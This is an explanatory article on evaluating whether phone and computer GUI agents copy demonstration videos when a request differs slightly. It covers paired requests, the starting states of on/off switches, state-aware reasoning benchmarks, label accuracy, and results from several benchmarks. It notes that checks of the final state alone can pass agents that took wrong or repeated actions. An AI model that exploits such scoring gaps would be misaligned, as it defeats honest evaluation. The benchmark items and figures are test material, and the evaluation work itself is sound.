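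D'Oro and colleagues also built a real copying agent, a script that replays a successful series of taps without looking at the screen. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, where each task always begins in the same state, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time, while the model whose successes it replayed succeeded 32.7% of the time. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. The script's few successes there were on requests such as "logout", where the button stays in the same place. The DigiWorld experiment varied data, themes and starting screens as well as values, so the values alone may not account for the script's lower success rate.

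Larger edits seem to make earlier experience less useful, at least when a model learns by training. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by trial and error on AndroidWorld tasks. The model improved by 26.1% on familiar templates with new values, such as another contact's name and number, by 15.7% on new templates in familiar apps, and by 8.3% in new apps. They kept the average difficulty nearly equal across the three tests, so harder tasks probably don't explain the smaller improvements.

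Guidance in the prompt is closer to a demonstration and may behave differently. In *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), an agent practised in an app and wrote notes on how to use it, while the model stayed unchanged. With the notes, success rose from 27.1% to 35.0% on practised templates with new values, and from 38.6% to 48.1% on templates the agent had not practised. The notes therefore still helped when the task changed, though the sizes of the two gains can't be compared because the tests used different models and apps.

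Templates are a better source of instruction pairs than finished task lists, which may deliberately leave out the most similar requests. For *Mobile-Bench-v2*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 12,854 instructions from 800 templates, using a procedure that discards any instruction too similar to another. This helps keep the benchmark varied, but it tends to remove the near-duplicates that a paired test needs. Some templates don't allow variation, however. Gu and colleagues had to drop 38 of AndroidWorld's 116 templates because new random seeds gave no distinct tasks.

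### Rules for writing pairs

The two requests in a pair should differ in only one detail. If the altered request has both a new number and a new list, as in the whitelist pair, either change may cause a failure. The requests should also have similar wording and length, and the task should keep its structure. The prompt that generates task variants in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) is a useful example to follow. It fixes the apps, the workflow and the kind of output, and varies only names and data. It controls difficulty through the number of entries to handle and the number of similar-looking items that could confuse the agent, so a tester can keep both numbers the same within a pair.

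Both requests must be possible on the test phone, which is easy to get wrong when a program fills in the values. *MAPLE* (2026) discusses 13 AndroidWorld tasks with problems in the task design or the success check, and mentions brittle parameters as one cause of failure. D'Oro and colleagues' software checks in advance that, for example, an account holds enough money for the requested transfer. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) keeps a task only if a person can finish it with the agent's basic actions. Requests to start and stop a recording can't share a sensible starting state, because "stop recording" makes sense only while a recording is already running. A paused stopwatch is better, because an agent can either start it or reset it.

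Before running any agent, the tester should replay the demonstration's taps and check whether the result satisfies the altered request. If it does, the tester can't use that pair of instructions to detect copying when the agent starts from the same state.

Even a careful pair may contain one request that is slightly harder than the other. Reversing the roles deals with this. The tester records a second video, of someone dialling 321, and gives the agent both requests with each video. Write $s(r, d)$ for the success rate on request $r$ after demonstration $d$, and call the two tasks $A$ and $B$. The average cost of a mismatch is then

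$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,s(A,A) - s(B,A) + s(B,B) - s(A,B)\,\big]$$

Suppose that, after a video of 123, an agent succeeds on 95% of requests for 123 and 80% of requests for 321, a drop of 15 points. After a video of 321, it succeeds on 85% of requests for 321 and 90% of requests for 123, so success is 5 points higher on the altered request. Averaged over the two videos, altering the request lowers success by 5 points. The other 10 points of the first drop came from 321 being harder, though a habit of favouring 123 would produce the same result.

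Swapping the demonstrated task and the requested one works best when they differ in a value or a neighbouring target. When they differ by an added requirement, the swap changes which error is tested. If the video includes the countdown sound and the request doesn't, an agent that copies the video does too much instead of too little. With the deleted photos, the swap makes the error less harmful, because an agent that copies a video of someone restoring them only leaves the user with photos to delete again.

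The last addition is a paraphrase of each request, such as "make a tag called test" after a video of someone creating the tag "test". *MobileGym* (2026) supports this with 416 templates that can vary the phrasing, the values and the state of the app separately. If an agent fails both the paraphrase and the request for "mobile", it has a problem other than copying, perhaps with any wording that differs from the video's. The paraphrase should differ from the original at least as much as the altered request does, or the agent may find it easier to recognise.

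## Setting the starting state for on/off requests

Replaying the demonstration before a test matters most for on/off requests. The same tap can turn a switch on or off, so the result of repeating the demonstration's taps depends on whether the tester left the switch on or off.

### One switch, four cases

Suppose the video shows someone turning off auto brightness. The tester can ask for the setting to be off or on, and the switch can start on or off, which gives four cases:

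| Request | Switch starts on | Switch starts off |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off" (matching) | Needs a tap: copying succeeds | Already off: copying fails |
| "Turn on" (altered) | Already on: copying fails | Needs a tap: copying succeeds |

In two of the cases, the switch is already in the state the user wants, so the agent should change nothing and report completion. An agent that repeats the tap from the video fails both and succeeds in the other two, whether or not the request matches the video.

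The copying baseline therefore depends on which cases the tester includes. It is 50% if all four cases occur equally often and 100% if every request needs a tap. Many testers would choose the second design by default, since asking for something that is already done seems pointless.

Running the two requests in sequence without resetting the phone causes the same problem. If auto brightness starts on, a copying agent's first tap turns it off for "turn off" and its second tap turns it back on for "turn on", so the agent passes both. If auto brightness starts off, the same agent fails both.

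Restoring the switch to its starting state between runs fixes this. Apart from chance, an agent whose actions don't depend on the request will then tap the switch in both runs or in neither, so it will get exactly one of the two requests right.

One starting state is still not enough, because an agent can also ignore the switch. Imagine an agent that taps whenever the request contains "turn on" and reports completion whenever it contains "turn off", without looking at the current setting. It passes both requests if the switch starts off and fails both if it starts on. Write $w$ for the wanted state and $s$ for the current state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The right action is then

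$$\text{tap} = w \oplus s$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. An agent with a fixed rule based only on $w$, or only on $s$, gets exactly two of the four cases right. An agent that ignores the request and taps at random gets both requests right from one starting state with a probability of at most 1/4, so it gets all four cases right with a probability of at most 1/16. Using several switches makes a lucky pass less likely.

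The four cases also help show what an agent is copying. Instead of repeating the tap, an agent might reproduce the end state in the video by checking the switch and making sure it ends up off. This agent gets both "turn off" cases right and both "turn on" cases wrong. The best single case for detecting copying is a request to turn on a switch that is already on, because repeating the tap and reproducing the end state both fail. However, copying may not be the cause of a failure there, since some agents tap switches too readily even without a demonstration.

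Some two-way choices avoid the problem. In one published pair, the first request is to make the alarm turn off with a swipe up, and the altered request is to make it turn off with a button press. If the clock app shows these as a list of options, tapping "swipe up" selects it whatever was selected before, so an agent that repeats the actions in the video fails the altered request from either starting state.

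### The eight flips in the Mobile-Agent-V test

Wang and colleagues don't report whether they reset the phone between runs, so the switches' starting positions are unknown. This matters most for the six flips among the ten basic requests. Copying the video would fulfil all six if each switch started where the altered request needed a tap, which would put the copying baseline at 60% or higher. It would fulfil none of them if each switch started where it did in its video. The normal and advanced levels have one flip each, so the starting positions could change the baseline by only ten points at each level.

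The system's prompts partly allow for requests that are already satisfied. After the first step, they include an instruction to finish if the history and the current screen show that the task is complete. But when the altered request is the opposite of the one in the video, matching the phone to the video leads to the wrong action from either starting state. Suppose the video shows a switch being turned off and the altered request is "turn on". If the switch is already on, the phone looks like the video just before the tap, so the model would tap when it should finish. If the switch is off, the phone looks like the last frame, which the program labels as the place to stop, although this request needs a tap.

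The wording of a flip can also be ambiguous. The advanced request to "open three-finger screenshots" presumably means to turn the feature on, but an agent could reasonably open the setting's page and stop. Using "turn on" instead of "open" avoids this problem.

### A benchmark made of switches

An agent can pass all four cases only if it compares the request with the switch's current state. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on thousands of screenshots. Its state control benchmark includes no demonstrations, so an agent's mistakes can't come from copying one.

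Wu and colleagues took phone screenshots associated with on/off requests from six public datasets and used a program to find the tappable elements. Two AI models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, independently decided whether each element was a toggle, what it controlled and whether it was on. Wu and colleagues kept a toggle only when the two models agreed, which left 40,918 toggles.

Each toggle yields two requests about the same screenshot. If the screenshot shows notifications switched on, the agent should tap the toggle when asked to turn them off and declare the task complete when asked to turn them on. Of the 81,836 items, 73,652 are for training and 8,184 for testing. Exactly half the test items need a tap, and both requests about a toggle are always in the same split. About 92% of the test items come from one dataset, Android in the Wild.

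The agent sees one screenshot and chooses one action. It doesn't have to find the right page, so the benchmark leaves out much of the work of changing a setting on a phone.

Wu and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The action-type score measures only whether the agent was right to tap or to stop. For the exact-action score, a tap must also land on the toggle or very close to it. They allow an error of 4% of the screen instead of the usual 14%, because a tap 14% away from a small switch may not work.

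The table shows their results in percent, with two imaginary agents added for comparison.

| Agent | Needs a tap: chose to tap | Needs a tap: hit the toggle | Already satisfied: left alone | Action type right | Exact action right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 15.3 | 58.8 | 75.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 6.6 | 47.8 | 72.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 68.7 | 30.3 |
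| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2 | 53.9 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 66.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 97.6 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 78.3 | 54.1 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 67.2 | 44.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 67.1 | 47.5 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.0 | 49.0 | 58.2 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| Always taps, perfect aim | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Never taps | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

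### Wrong decisions and misplaced taps

OS-Atlas-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, made 52.10% of the needed taps correctly and left alone 35.80% of the switches that were already in the requested state. Its exact-action score is the average of the two, 43.95%, which is lower than the 50% a program would score by declaring every task complete.

OS-Atlas got the action type right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that always taps, which suggests that it didn't ignore the request and the switch. But it leaned heavily towards tapping, and when a tap was needed, it tapped the wrong place nearly half the time.

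Misplaced taps have an even larger effect on the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 chose to tap in 92% of the cases that needed it, but only about one in six of those taps hit the toggle, compared with a little over one in five of Gemini's. GPT-5 made the right decision more often than OS-Atlas but has a lower exact-action score. The action types therefore suggest that GPT-5 is better at telling "turn on" from "turn off", while the exact-action scores alone would lead a reader to conclude the opposite.

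Wu and colleagues attribute the misses to the models' limited ability to locate things on a screen, but the test may exaggerate this weakness. They gave the general-purpose models a prompt written for UI-TARS, so a model accustomed to a different coordinate format might have picked the right switch but reported its position wrongly. Some taps that missed the toggle might also have worked on a phone, because on many Android settings pages a tap anywhere on the row changes the switch.

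When a request is already satisfied, an agent can wrongly try to tap the switch, miss, and still get full credit in a live test that checks only the final setting. GPT-5 chose to tap on 36.1% of already-satisfied requests, but its taps would have hit the switch on only 3.0%. For OS-Atlas, the figures were 64.1% and 28.7%. A tester should therefore record attempted taps as well as the final setting.

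Qwen-2-VL-72B has the best scores in the table, but its lead over the other models is probably smaller than it looks because it also helped write the answers. If it misread a toggle that GLM-4V read correctly, that toggle dropped out of the benchmark. If both misread it, the mistake became the official answer.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The table is still useful as a warning about scoring and as evidence that agents have made unnecessary taps even with no demonstration to copy.

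### Teaching an agent to compare

Wu and colleagues propose State-aware Reasoning (StaR) as a remedy. Before acting, the agent writes down whether the switch is on, which state the user wants, and whether the two differ. It then follows the $w \oplus s$ rule, tapping if they differ and otherwise finishing.

They tried putting these steps in the prompt, telling the agent the state of the switch, doing both, and training the agent to reason this way. The table shows the percentage of switches already in the requested state that each agent left alone.

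| Agent | No help | Steps in the prompt | Told the state | Both | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.1 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 40.0 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 72.7 | 96.5 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 97.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 58.2 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 96.3 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 59.0 | 82.0 | 72.9 | 85.1 | – |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 79.0 | 80.1 | 92.2 | 89.5 | – |

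Telling OS-Atlas the state of the switch barely helped, so misreading the screen can't explain most of its unnecessary taps. It seems to have had more trouble using the state than reading it. Qwen shows the opposite pattern, gaining 13 points when told the state and about one point from the steps. Testers can use the same method in a flip test. If an agent is told that a switch is already in the requested position and still taps it, misreading the screen is unlikely to be the reason.

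Wu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting offers no fundamental improvement is fair for the exact-action score, because a prompt does little for an agent's aim, but it understates the effect on decisions. With a simpler prompt that only asked the agent to pay attention to the toggle's state, GPT-5 left alone 76.9% of the switches that were already in the requested state, up from 58.8%, and Gemini left alone 66.3%, up from 38.6%. However, GPT-5 chose to tap slightly less often when a tap was needed (87.3% of cases, down from 91.9%). Testers who compare agents on flips should therefore give every agent the same advice about the toggle's state.

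Training had a much larger effect. OS-Atlas's exact-action score rose from 44.0% to 79.7%, and the other three trained agents gained between 15 and 30 points. Most of the remaining errors were misplaced taps. After training, OS-Atlas chose to tap in 95.8% of the cases that needed a tap but hit the toggle in only 63.0%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the three reasoning steps. The agents trained on items from the same source as the test items, so they would probably have improved with other kinds of explanation too. OS-Atlas got the action type right 67.2% of the time before training and 96.1% after training with all three steps. It scored 90.0% when trained without the step of reading the switch, and 90.6% without the step of working out the wanted state. Using all three steps instead of two therefore added about six points to a gain that was already more than twenty.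 Wu and colleagues didn't report results for training on the correct actions alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning adds in total.

### How far to trust the labels

AI models labelled the toggles, so some of the official answers are wrong. Wu and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that 91% of the on/off labels and 92.5% of the descriptions of what the toggle controlled were right.

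They had expected agreement between two models to remove most mistakes. If the models are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and err independently, agreement multiplies the odds that a label is right. The share $c$ of correct labels among those they agree on then satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{a}{1-a} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities at 0.81 and 0.80 from a separate check of 100 examples, and with these values the formula gives about 94%. The lower figure in the final check could be due to chance, or the models could tend to misread the same switches, in which case agreement removes fewer errors than the formula predicts.

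A wrong on/off label reverses the official answer to both requests about that toggle. If 9% of the labels are wrong, an agent that reads every switch correctly would match only 91% of the official action types. The trained OS-Atlas matched 96.1% and missed only 3.9%, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the labels on at least 5.1% of the items. This is probably because its training data came from the same two models and contained the same kinds of mistakes.

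Under these assumptions, the agent's true accuracy on action type lies between 87.1%, if every disagreement was over a correct label, and 94.9%, if every disagreement was over a wrong one. A sample of 200 gives only an estimate of the error rate, so the true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%, all of which is below the agent's 96.1%.

The main finding about untrained agents holds despite label errors of about 9%. OS-Atlas tapped in 64% of the already-satisfied cases, far more often than those errors could explain. But the errors make it unwise to rank trained agents whose scores differ by a fraction of a point. In a small paired test, a person can avoid these errors by setting each switch and writing down its position.

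### Already-satisfied requests on a live phone

A screenshot benchmark allows only one action, but an agent on a phone can keep tapping. Wu and colleagues also ran three of the agents on 20 tasks on a simulated Android phone, including tasks involving Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, alarms, YouTube captions and Chrome settings. Training raised OS-Atlas from 2 successes to 11, AgentCPM-GUI from 4 to 8.5 and UI-TARS from 7 to 8. AgentCPM-GUI got the half point for completing one part of a two-part task.

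To prepare the agents for longer tasks, Wu and colleagues also trained them on multi-step recordings. For pages without the relevant switch, they added reasoning that the switch is not on the screen. This teaches the agents to make the comparison only when they reach the switch.

Only four of the 20 tasks have names indicating that the requested setting is already in place: turning Wi-Fi on, Wi-Fi off, Bluetooth on and Bluetooth off. The published results combine all 20 tasks, so the improvement could come mainly from better aim or navigation. UI-TARS improved by only one task, which is too small a gain to mean much.

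In one published run, Wu and colleagues asked the untrained OS-Atlas to turn Wi-Fi on when it was already on. The agent misread the switch as off and tapped it, then kept turning Wi-Fi off and on until the run failed. After training, it recognised that Wi-Fi was on and finished without tapping. In a loop like this, Wi-Fi ends up on if the agent has tapped an even number of times when it runs out of steps, so a check of the final state alone could pass an agent that had interrupted the connection several times.

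AndroidWorld, the test environment on which the live tasks are based, also includes requests that are already satisfied, with names ending in "Verify". H Company's *Android World Task*, a published record of an agent's run, shows an agent asked to turn off Bluetooth when it is already off. The agent went through the settings menus, planning to open the Bluetooth page "to toggle". Once there, it saw that the switch was off and reported success without tapping it. This is the right behaviour, because the agent has to find the switch to know its state, but one run can't show how reliable an agent is.

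Rawles and colleagues write that AndroidWorld's software also cleans up after each task. It uses the same versions of Android and the apps every time, and sets the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task. These steps prevent one run from changing the starting state of the next.

The starting state matters for tasks with partial marks. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app, and each step is worth half the marks. If Wi-Fi were already on, an agent that opened the app without touching the setting would get full marks. That would be correct if the agent had checked the switch, but an agent that forgot about Wi-Fi would get the same score.

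Benchmark designers usually have good reason to exclude requests that the starting state already satisfies, since an agent can fulfil them by doing nothing. D'Oro and colleagues want an automatic check that each randomly generated task is not trivial, and point out that AndroidWorld has no such check across all its configurations. A flip test still needs already-satisfied requests, because repeating the tap fails on them. If the test includes equally many requests that need a tap, an agent that does nothing gets only half the cases right.

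For the full test, the tester sets the switch by program or by hand, confirms its position, and restores the whole phone before every run. One demonstration needs four runs, and adding the reverse demonstration makes eight. It is best to avoid settings that change each other. Airplane mode, for example, can turn off Wi-Fi, so a tester who uses both may start a run from the wrong state without noticing.

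### The rest of what is on the phone

Besides the position of the switch, the starting state includes messages, contacts and saved items, which also affect what the agent sees. Park, Shim and Gong (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the content of the apps to suit different users in the cross-user experiment in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*.

The researchers built ten fictional users from profiles of people's interests and filled ten apps with matching videos, posts, songs, chats and other items. Each user had 120 tasks. Half targeted an item that every user had, so the request's wording could stay the same, and half targeted an item from the user's own content. They restored the stored starting state before each run and tested six openly available agents.

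Success averaged 50.0% and ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. On the tasks with shared targets, the gap between the best and worst users was 6.94 points. Each user's average on these tasks comes from 360 runs, and ten such averages could differ by several points by chance, so this gap alone is weak evidence that app content matters.

Consistency across users is more revealing than the overall success rate. MAI-UI, one of the better agents, succeeded on 53.4% of the tasks overall, but it succeeded for all ten users in only 25.8% of task conditions. The researchers used settings that remove most randomness from a model's output, so repeated runs on identical screens should usually have had the same result. Part of the inconsistency comes from the personal targets, which differ between users and may not be equally easy to find.

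Park and colleagues also divided the tasks into subgoals, and found that the agents' success rate on these was about 12 points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that were the same for everyone. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the shared screens often require only pressing a menu button, while the personal ones require picking an item from a list.

In many failures, the agent chose the wrong item from a list, and this happened more often when it still had to scroll to reach the right one. In one run, the request gave the exact title of a Reddit post, but the agent opened a post with a similar title before the right one appeared on screen. In another, the right video was visible, but the agent chose a different one from the same list.

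If a matching request names the first chat in a list and the altered request names the twentieth, an agent might fail the altered request because it stopped scrolling too soon. A tester could mistake this for copying the demonstration, especially if the agent chose the chat shown in the video. Both chats should therefore be visible without scrolling, or equally far down the list, with the same number of similar names around each. Restoring the same saved copy of the phone's state before each run keeps the chat positions and switch settings the same.

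## Comparing matching, altered and absent demonstrations

If a phone starts every run in the same state and an agent does worse on a request after a video of a slightly different task than after a video of the right one, the different video may have misled it, or the agent may have lacked knowledge that only the right video would have supplied. Mobile-Agent-V's results don't show which explanation is correct. To find out, a tester has to keep the request fixed and vary the demonstration, including some runs without one.

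### Four conditions for each request

Take the request "add 123456 to the whitelist" and call this task $A$. A full test runs it under four conditions:

- no demonstration
- a matching demonstration, in which someone adds that number to the whitelist
- a demonstration of a near-identical task, $B$, in which someone adds the number to the blacklist
- an unrelated demonstration, $U$, in which someone changes the alarm sound

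As before, $s(r, d)$ is the success rate on request $r$ after demonstration $d$, and $\varnothing$ now stands for no demonstration.

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $s(A,A) - s(A,\varnothing)$ | How much the right demonstration helps |
| $s(A,B) - s(A,\varnothing)$ | Net effect of the near-identical demonstration: transfer if positive, harm if negative |
| $s(A,U) - s(A,\varnothing)$ | Effect of having any demonstration in the prompt |
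| $s(A,B) - s(A,U)$ | The part of the effect that depends on the content of the near-identical demonstration |

The gap between the matching and near-identical demonstrations is the difference between the first two rows:

$$s(A,A) - s(A,B) = \big[s(A,A) - s(A,\varnothing)\big] - \big[s(A,B) - s(A,\varnothing)\big]$$

A large gap can therefore mean that the right demonstration helps a lot, that the near-identical one does harm, or both.

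The unrelated demonstration tests whether a video distracts an agent simply by adding a lot of material to the prompt. If success falls as much after the alarm video as after the blacklist video, the resemblance between the two lists isn't the cause. The unrelated video should be about as long as the others and come from a different app, since any video of the same app can teach an agent where the menus are.

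Running task $B$ under the same conditions brings the total to eight for each pair, or sixteen for an on/off flip, which needs both starting positions. The prompt should otherwise stay the same. Mobile-Agent-V's prompt advises the agent to follow the video, so the tester has to remove that sentence from the no-demonstration runs but keep it in the runs with the unrelated video.

### The same drop from two causes

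The numbers in this example are invented. Two agents each receive the whitelist request 100 times under each condition, and the table shows how often they succeed.

| Demonstration | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 85 |
| Unrelated (alarm sound) | 44 | 83 |
| Near-identical (blacklist) | 50 | 50 |
| Matching (whitelist) | 90 | 90 |

Both agents do 40 points worse with the blacklist video than with the whitelist video. Without the top two rows, the two agents would look the same.

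Agent X usually fails without a demonstration video. The whitelist video doubles its success rate, while the blacklist video makes little difference. The agent's main problem is missing knowledge.

Agent Y usually succeeds without a demonstration, and the blacklist video lowers its success rate by 35 points. The alarm video lowers it by only two, so prompt length can't explain the drop. Agent Y is probably copying the video, which the tester can confirm by checking whether the number is on the blacklist. Better videos would help Agent X, but Agent Y needs to give the request more weight.

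With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of Agent Y's 35-point loss is about 6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the loss. If there were only ten runs per condition, the standard error would be about 19 points, and a loss of the same size could easily be due to chance.

Agent X may be copying too. The blacklist video might teach it how to reach the call-blocking menu, so that it gets to the right page in 80 runs but then chooses the blacklist in 30 of them, which would still leave 50 successes. A net gain from a near-identical demonstration therefore doesn't rule out copying. The tester could add a video that stops just before the person chooses a list. If Agent X succeeds 80 times with the shortened video, the end of the full video was reducing its successes.

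The choice of task also limits what the comparison can show. A misleading video can't lower the success rate on a task the agent always fails without help, and a good video can't raise it on a task the agent always completes. Tasks that the agent completes about half the time without help leave room for the rate to rise or fall.

### More and less similar demonstrations on phones

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison on Android in *LearnAct*. Their benchmark, LearnGUI, pairs each task with demonstrations of other tasks in the same app. In the offline part, the agent sees screens from a recording of a person doing the task and chooses the next action at each step. The score is the share of steps where the agent's action matches the person's.

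The agent receives each demonstration as a list of raw actions with a written description of each action. The table shows the scores in percent with no demonstration, with one drawn at random from the same app, and with the one whose instruction was most similar to the request.

| Model | None | Random, same app | Most similar, same app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3 | 41.6 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5 | 38.2 | 46.0 |
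| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5 | 49.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 77.5 | 80.1 | 82.8 |

The last two models had trained on LearnGUI's training tasks, which partly explains their high scores without a demonstration.

A random demonstration raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 11.3 points, compared with 19 for the most similar one, so much of the benefit didn't depend on seeing a similar task. The raw actions include screen coordinates, so any demonstration from the app shows the model where some buttons are and how to write a position. The scores fit this explanation. With one demonstration, the model chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, only 4 to 6 points more often, but it chose the right type with the right details, such as where to tap or what text to enter, 16 to 25 points more often.

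Liu and colleagues also graded how similar each demonstration was to the task, separately for the screens and for the actions. They counted the top 30% of similarity scores as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 23.2 points when both were high, 25.1 when only the actions were similar, 17.6 when only the screens were similar, and 15.6 when neither was. All five models gained in all four groups, and each gained least when neither was similar. The groups contain different tasks, and the group where both were high has only 37, so the exact order of the gains means little. But demonstrations of fairly different tasks evidently helped on average.

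That average could hide copying on near-duplicates. Requests to dim two different lights in the living room would fall in the most similar group, but an agent that repeated the demonstration would dim the wrong light. The scoring could also miss copying, because typed text counts as correct if its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right text, is above 0.5. If the measure compares words, and an agent that should type "buy bread tomorrow" copies "buy milk tomorrow" from the demonstration, two of the three words match. The F1 score is then 0.67, so the text counts as correct.

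The live part of LearnGUI avoids this problem. It uses 101 AndroidWorld tasks and their built-in success checks. One demonstration raised the success rate from 18.1% to 32.8% for UI-TARS-7B, from 9.9% to 21.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and from 47.6% to 56.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

In the three runs that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the demonstration and the request share a template but have different values, so the requests count as altered instructions. In one run, the demonstration deletes a calendar event called "Workshop on Annual Report" on 26 October, and the agent correctly deleted "Review session for Annual Report" on 25 October. AndroidWorld's values are random, so many of the other tasks probably had similar demonstrations. If so, demonstrations with the wrong values did more good than harm overall. The researchers didn't run the same requests with demonstrations that had the right values,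 so it isn't possible to say how much the mismatch hurt performance.

The researchers compared putting the demonstrations in the prompt with training the model on them. UI-TARS-7B matched slightly more of the recorded actions after training than with a demonstration in the prompt (84.3% versus 82.8%), but succeeded on fewer live tasks (23.7% versus 32.8%). Qwen2-VL-7B showed the same pattern. The researchers explain that random values make memorising the demonstrated actions less useful.

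### Demonstrations of the same task

When the demonstration matches the request, close copying can be an advantage. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) presents a desktop agent that strictly follows a single demonstration, with extra modules to check each result and recover from interruptions such as pop-up windows. The agent completed 60% of a set of tasks that all the top-ranked agents had failed. But if the request differs slightly from the demonstration, an agent like this could still copy the wrong detail, such as dialing 123 as demonstrated when the user asked for 321.

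Tencent's researchers tried to discourage copying in *UI-Mate* by leaving out the recorded coordinates, which stops the agent from repeating taps at fixed positions. But the written steps can still contain values from the recording. One published example, from a game-making task, includes setting a bullet's speed to about 300. If a user wanted 400, the agent's prompt would still contain the wrong number.

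The training is meant to deal with such conflicts. In most training examples, the demonstration matches the screen and the agent should follow it. In others, the agent has to correct steps that don't fit the screen or ignore an irrelevant demonstration. The researchers also left routine actions such as scrolling out of the training demonstrations, so the agent couldn't succeed by copying the listed steps.

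These examples teach the agent to trust the screen over the demonstration. In the dialling example, the keypad looks the same as in the video, and only the request differs from what the video shows. The training data also includes demonstrations of similar but not identical tasks, which may teach the agent to handle this kind of conflict, but the published results don't establish whether they do.

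Those results come mainly from OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications. For 33 of the tasks, the demonstration is a stronger agent's successful run on the same task. Adding the demonstration raised the share of runs that met every requirement from 17.2% to 35.4%, and the average progress score from 67.9% to 81.1%. The instructions, starting states, step limits and checking programs were the same with and without the demonstration, so the 18-point gain in full successes isolates the effect of the demonstration, $s(A,A) - s(A,\varnothing)$.

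An agent could also gain from the demonstration by replaying it, so this result does not show how agents handle altered requests. OSWorkerBench includes 45 other pairings that could test this. Each uses a person's recording of a related task with a similar workflow but different names, values and starting data. *UI-Mate* gives no overall result for the 45 tasks and leaves that evaluation to future work.

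It does mention a pilot on ten of them. The demonstrations helped on balance after the researchers repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task. For instance, if the recording covered one customer and the request involved three, the agent would receive those steps three times. The researchers had done part of the adaptation for the agent, but they still considered its performance too unstable for a main result.

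A demonstration of the same task can also lower an agent's score. On 30 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, same-task demonstrations raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%, but the score fell on four tasks. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the procedure or followed it when it conflicted with the screen. A tester who sees a loss after a near-identical demonstration should therefore check whether a matching one causes a similar loss. The average gain is probably larger than it would be on typical tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed without help and that a stronger agent could do.

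Success rates also don't always show how a demonstration affects an agent's actions. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a simulated robot, copied a way of passing objects between the robot's arms, yet scored 38.0 without a demonstration, 39.9 with a visual one and 35.2 with a written one.

### The same rule with new data

Evidence on current models comes from *ICLWorld*, a benchmark that researchers at Tsinghua University released in November 2026. It has 110 computer tasks (on websites and a desktop) and 50 tasks for a simulated robot, but no phone tasks.

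Each task combines a goal with an unusual rule for reaching it. Every rule has three versions, with the same goal and starting situation. In one task, the goal is to rewrite three customers' notification drafts. One version of the rule requires a capital letter at the start of every word, and another requires a lowercase first letter and capitals for the rest. The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it, and a program checks the final result.

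The researchers tested six models under up to three conditions:

- REPLAY restores the situation in the video.
- RESAMPLE keeps the app, goal and rule but changes the data.
- RELOCATE also keeps the goal and rule but moves the task to an app with a different layout and style.

For example, a video shows someone changing the capitalisation of three song titles. In RESAMPLE, the library contains different songs, so an agent that types the titles from the video will fail. This resembles changing a value in a phone request, except that the agent should still follow the capitalisation rule in the video and apply it to the new titles.

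Thirteen of the computer tasks allow a direct comparison of REPLAY and RESAMPLE. The table shows success rates in percent, and each task accounts for 7.7 percentage points.

| Model | Video, REPLAY | Video, RESAMPLE | Text, REPLAY | Text, RESAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
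| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.6 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.2 | 15.4 | 53.8 | 53.8 |

With video, average success fell by 29.5 points when the data changed. The four weaker models fell from 84.6% to 46.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together fell from 100% to 88.5%, or three fewer successful runs out of 26. *ICLWorld* describes these two as staying above 85%. Their average did, but GPT-6 Astra alone was just below that.

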